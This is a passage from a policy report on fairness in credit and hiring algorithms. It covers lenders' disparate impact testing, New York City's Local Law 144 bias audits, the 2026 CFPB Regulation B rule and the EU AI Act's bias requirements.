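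Models lose accuracy as the world changes, and some firms let performance fall by 2.5 or even 5 percent before they retrain. Two vendors thought it inconsistent for a firm to tolerate such a loss through neglect but reject a smaller one that would let it approve more creditworthy applicants.

Fear of disparate treatment also hinders fairness work. To keep race out of their models, many firms forbid developers to see demographic data, and some forbid them to see the results of the disparate impact test. One engineer said developers "would just be told to change the model", without knowing what was wrong with it. Another institution limits how many times developers can use an automatic bias estimator, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out the demographic information. One engineer who wanted fairness designed in from the start said they left their company partly because developers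 were kept from this information.

Some firms work around the problem, with their lawyers' approval, by training many models without demographic data and then using that data only to choose among them. Black and colleagues think the law permits more than most of the industry believes, but a cautious lender will stay with a weaker method that examiners have already accepted.

The study reports what people say their firms do. It doesn't measure how far disparities fell, so it can't establish that a bank with an elaborate search approves more Black applicants than a bank without one. Of more than 100 practitioners invited, 35 took part, none of them from smaller institutions or state regulators. Some may have held back for legal reasons or made their programmes sound better than they were. Supervision is also confidential, so outsiders can't easily get the missing information.

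The interviews also do not isolate the effect of inspection. Banks had compliance departments and documentation habits for other reasons, and technology companies differ from banks in many ways besides the law. The study supports a narrower but still important finding, that people in different jobs at these firms say the work would shrink or stop if nobody could demand it.

### New York City's published audits

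New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, takes a lighter approach. It forbids employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless someone has audited the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. No official inspects the model, and the law relies largely on publicity instead.

The audit compares groups by sex and race. For a tool that selects applicants, it reports each group's selection rate and an "impact ratio", calculated like the adverse impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.8. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

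Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for these documents because the city keeps no public collection. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had one, although nearly all of them use software to process applications. Some employers had replaced old audits with new ones, so the earlier results disappeared.

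There may be few audits even if few employers are violating the law, because each employer decides whether its software counts as an automated decision tool under the law, and one that decides it doesn't has no audit to publish. An outsider therefore cannot tell a law-abiding employer from one that ignores the law. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) is named after this situation. Their search found 13 different audit reports, in which 96 percent of the impact ratios were above 0.8. That is reassuring only if the employers that published were typical.

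Published numbers can still be misleading. Suppose the tool in the example also rejected 25 women whose sex was missing from the records. The true selection rate for women would be 40 of 125, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a breach of the four-fifths rule in this way. For tools that score applicants, the audit reports how many people in each group scored above the median. If an employer interviews only the top ten of 200 applicants, nine of those ten could be men even if as many women as men scored above the median.

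Random selection would also produce equal ratios, so a good audit result doesn't show that the tool works. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an interview app's questions in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English.

The city's enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, judged it "ineffective" in December 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city's consumer protection department had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies. The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt's *NY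 State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also reports poor handling of complaints and little proactive enforcement, and adds that the department has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations.

Lending and hiring differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. But the city required a document that gives little evidence of whether anyone tried to improve the hiring tool, and then hardly checked whether it existed. Fair lending examiners could at least ask which alternatives a bank had tried.

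### Regulation B after July 2026

The federal government has since withdrawn much of the demand the interviewees described. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), under which the 1974 Act does not allow disparate impact claims. The bureau adopted the rule as proposed, though most of the about 64,500 people and organisations that commented opposed it. It took effect on 21 July.

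The bureau's main argument is that the Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action, whereas the 1974 Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. Opponents reply that Congress meant to include effects. When Congress extended the Act in 1976, a Senate report said courts and agencies could consider the effects of a creditor's practices, and cited the 1971 employment case as a guide. The bureau gives the report less weight than the Act's text.

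The two sides even describe the case law differently. The CFPB maintains that no court has made a specific holding on whether the Act covers disparate impact, while Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that it does. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, and part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a specific holding.

The bureau also worries that the effects test pushes lenders to take race into account to avoid liability. The interviews provide only limited support for this. Many lenders took great care to keep information about race from the people who built their models, even though this meant using worse methods. Lenders that compared groups to choose among finished models did use demographic information, but only in aggregate and not to make decisions about individuals.

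As of December 2026, the rule is in force and no court has ruled on it. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), fair housing groups and two companies sued in Washington in May but did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and the parties will file arguments until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Whichever side loses is likely to appeal.

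Inspection changed before the rule did. The bureau told Congress in spring 2026 that it had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The main regulator of national banks removed disparate impact from its examiners' handbook in 2025 (Steptoe, *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*), and the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing it in August 2026 (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). Much of examiners' influence comes from their discretion over what to check, and a new administration can use that discretion to drop disparate impact from inspections.

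Disparate treatment, including the deliberate use of a stand-in for race, is still illegal everywhere. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* also warns lenders not to abandon disparate impact analysis, because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still provide for it. A mortgage lender therefore has more reason to keep testing than the invented lender, which makes small personal loans. The invented lender's legal position now depends largely on the states where it operates.

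The rule also limits how lenders can repair past wrongs. A commercial lender may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special credit programme. The invented lender could not open a programme to group B alone, but it could probably still make an offer to everyone it had wrongly refused in the four districts, since it would be selecting people by how it had treated them, not by their ethnicity.

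### Bias in the EU AI Act

European law has moved towards imposing more duties. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or decide on public benefits as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

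The Act contains no equivalent of the four-fifths rule and doesn't say which fairness metric to use. That detail is supposed to come from technical standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC took on writing them, including one on managing bias. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Engineers on a standards committee may therefore make choices that legislators left open.

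Two parts of the Act address problems that American lenders described. First, a provider may process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under safeguards, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias in a high-risk system. Second, the authority that enforces the Act for banks is normally the one that already supervises their finances, so American-style inspection is possible. But providers of credit and hiring systems mostly assess their own compliance before selling them, and the Act does not explicitly require anyone to look for a less discriminatory alternative.

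The standards were not ready by their original 2025 deadline. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending and hiring. Even on the original timetable, authorities would have had only four months to enforce the rules by December 2026, so there is no European record to compare with the American one.

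### Paperwork

Some critics think legal duties mostly produce documents, and much in the lending interviews supports them. When a model shows a disparity, the bank typically prepares a memo for its regulator that describes the model, lists the variables and test results, and explains why it did not adopt any fairer alternative. One engineer said that many institutions want a "credible performance" of the search for alternatives, which is different from wanting the search to succeed. One lawyer's bank often didn't test ordinary models at all because it was confident it could defend them as standard practice. Earlier research on privacy and discrimination law also found firms putting on a show of compliance without changing much. For much the same reason, Deng and colleagues want regulation that puts substantive accountability ahead of procedure.

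Paperwork can still be useful if a competent person reads it and can ask for more. An examiner who reads a memo listing 40 rejected models might ask why the bank didn't try 5,000. A hiring audit on an employer's website doesn't prompt such questions from anyone with the power to insist on an answer. But lending examiners accepted too little. They gave no figure for how much performance a bank should sacrifice, and a bank could justify sacrificing none by citing its interest in profit.

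Some interviewees wanted the CFPB to set a numerical tolerance. A fixed tolerance of 1 percent would have stopped modellers from rejecting an alternative over a performance difference in the sixth decimal place. But banks might then have done no more than it required, and a prescribed method could have prevented the wider searches that some firms invented while the rules were vague. A rule should probably focus on the quality of the search, including how many alternatives the lender tried, how much performance it was willing to give up, and why it refused the best one. An examiner could check that by running the search again.

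The retreat in Washington is an unplanned test of this view. The two companies that joined the first lawsuit sell bias testing to lenders, and they expect to lose business now that the duty is gone, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. They have an interest in saying so, but their forecast matches what the interviewees predicted. Mortgage lending may be more informative, because mortgage borrowers can still sue over disparate impact but the bureau's examiners no longer look for it. If mortgage lenders cut their testing anyway, that would suggest that examinations mattered more than lawsuits.
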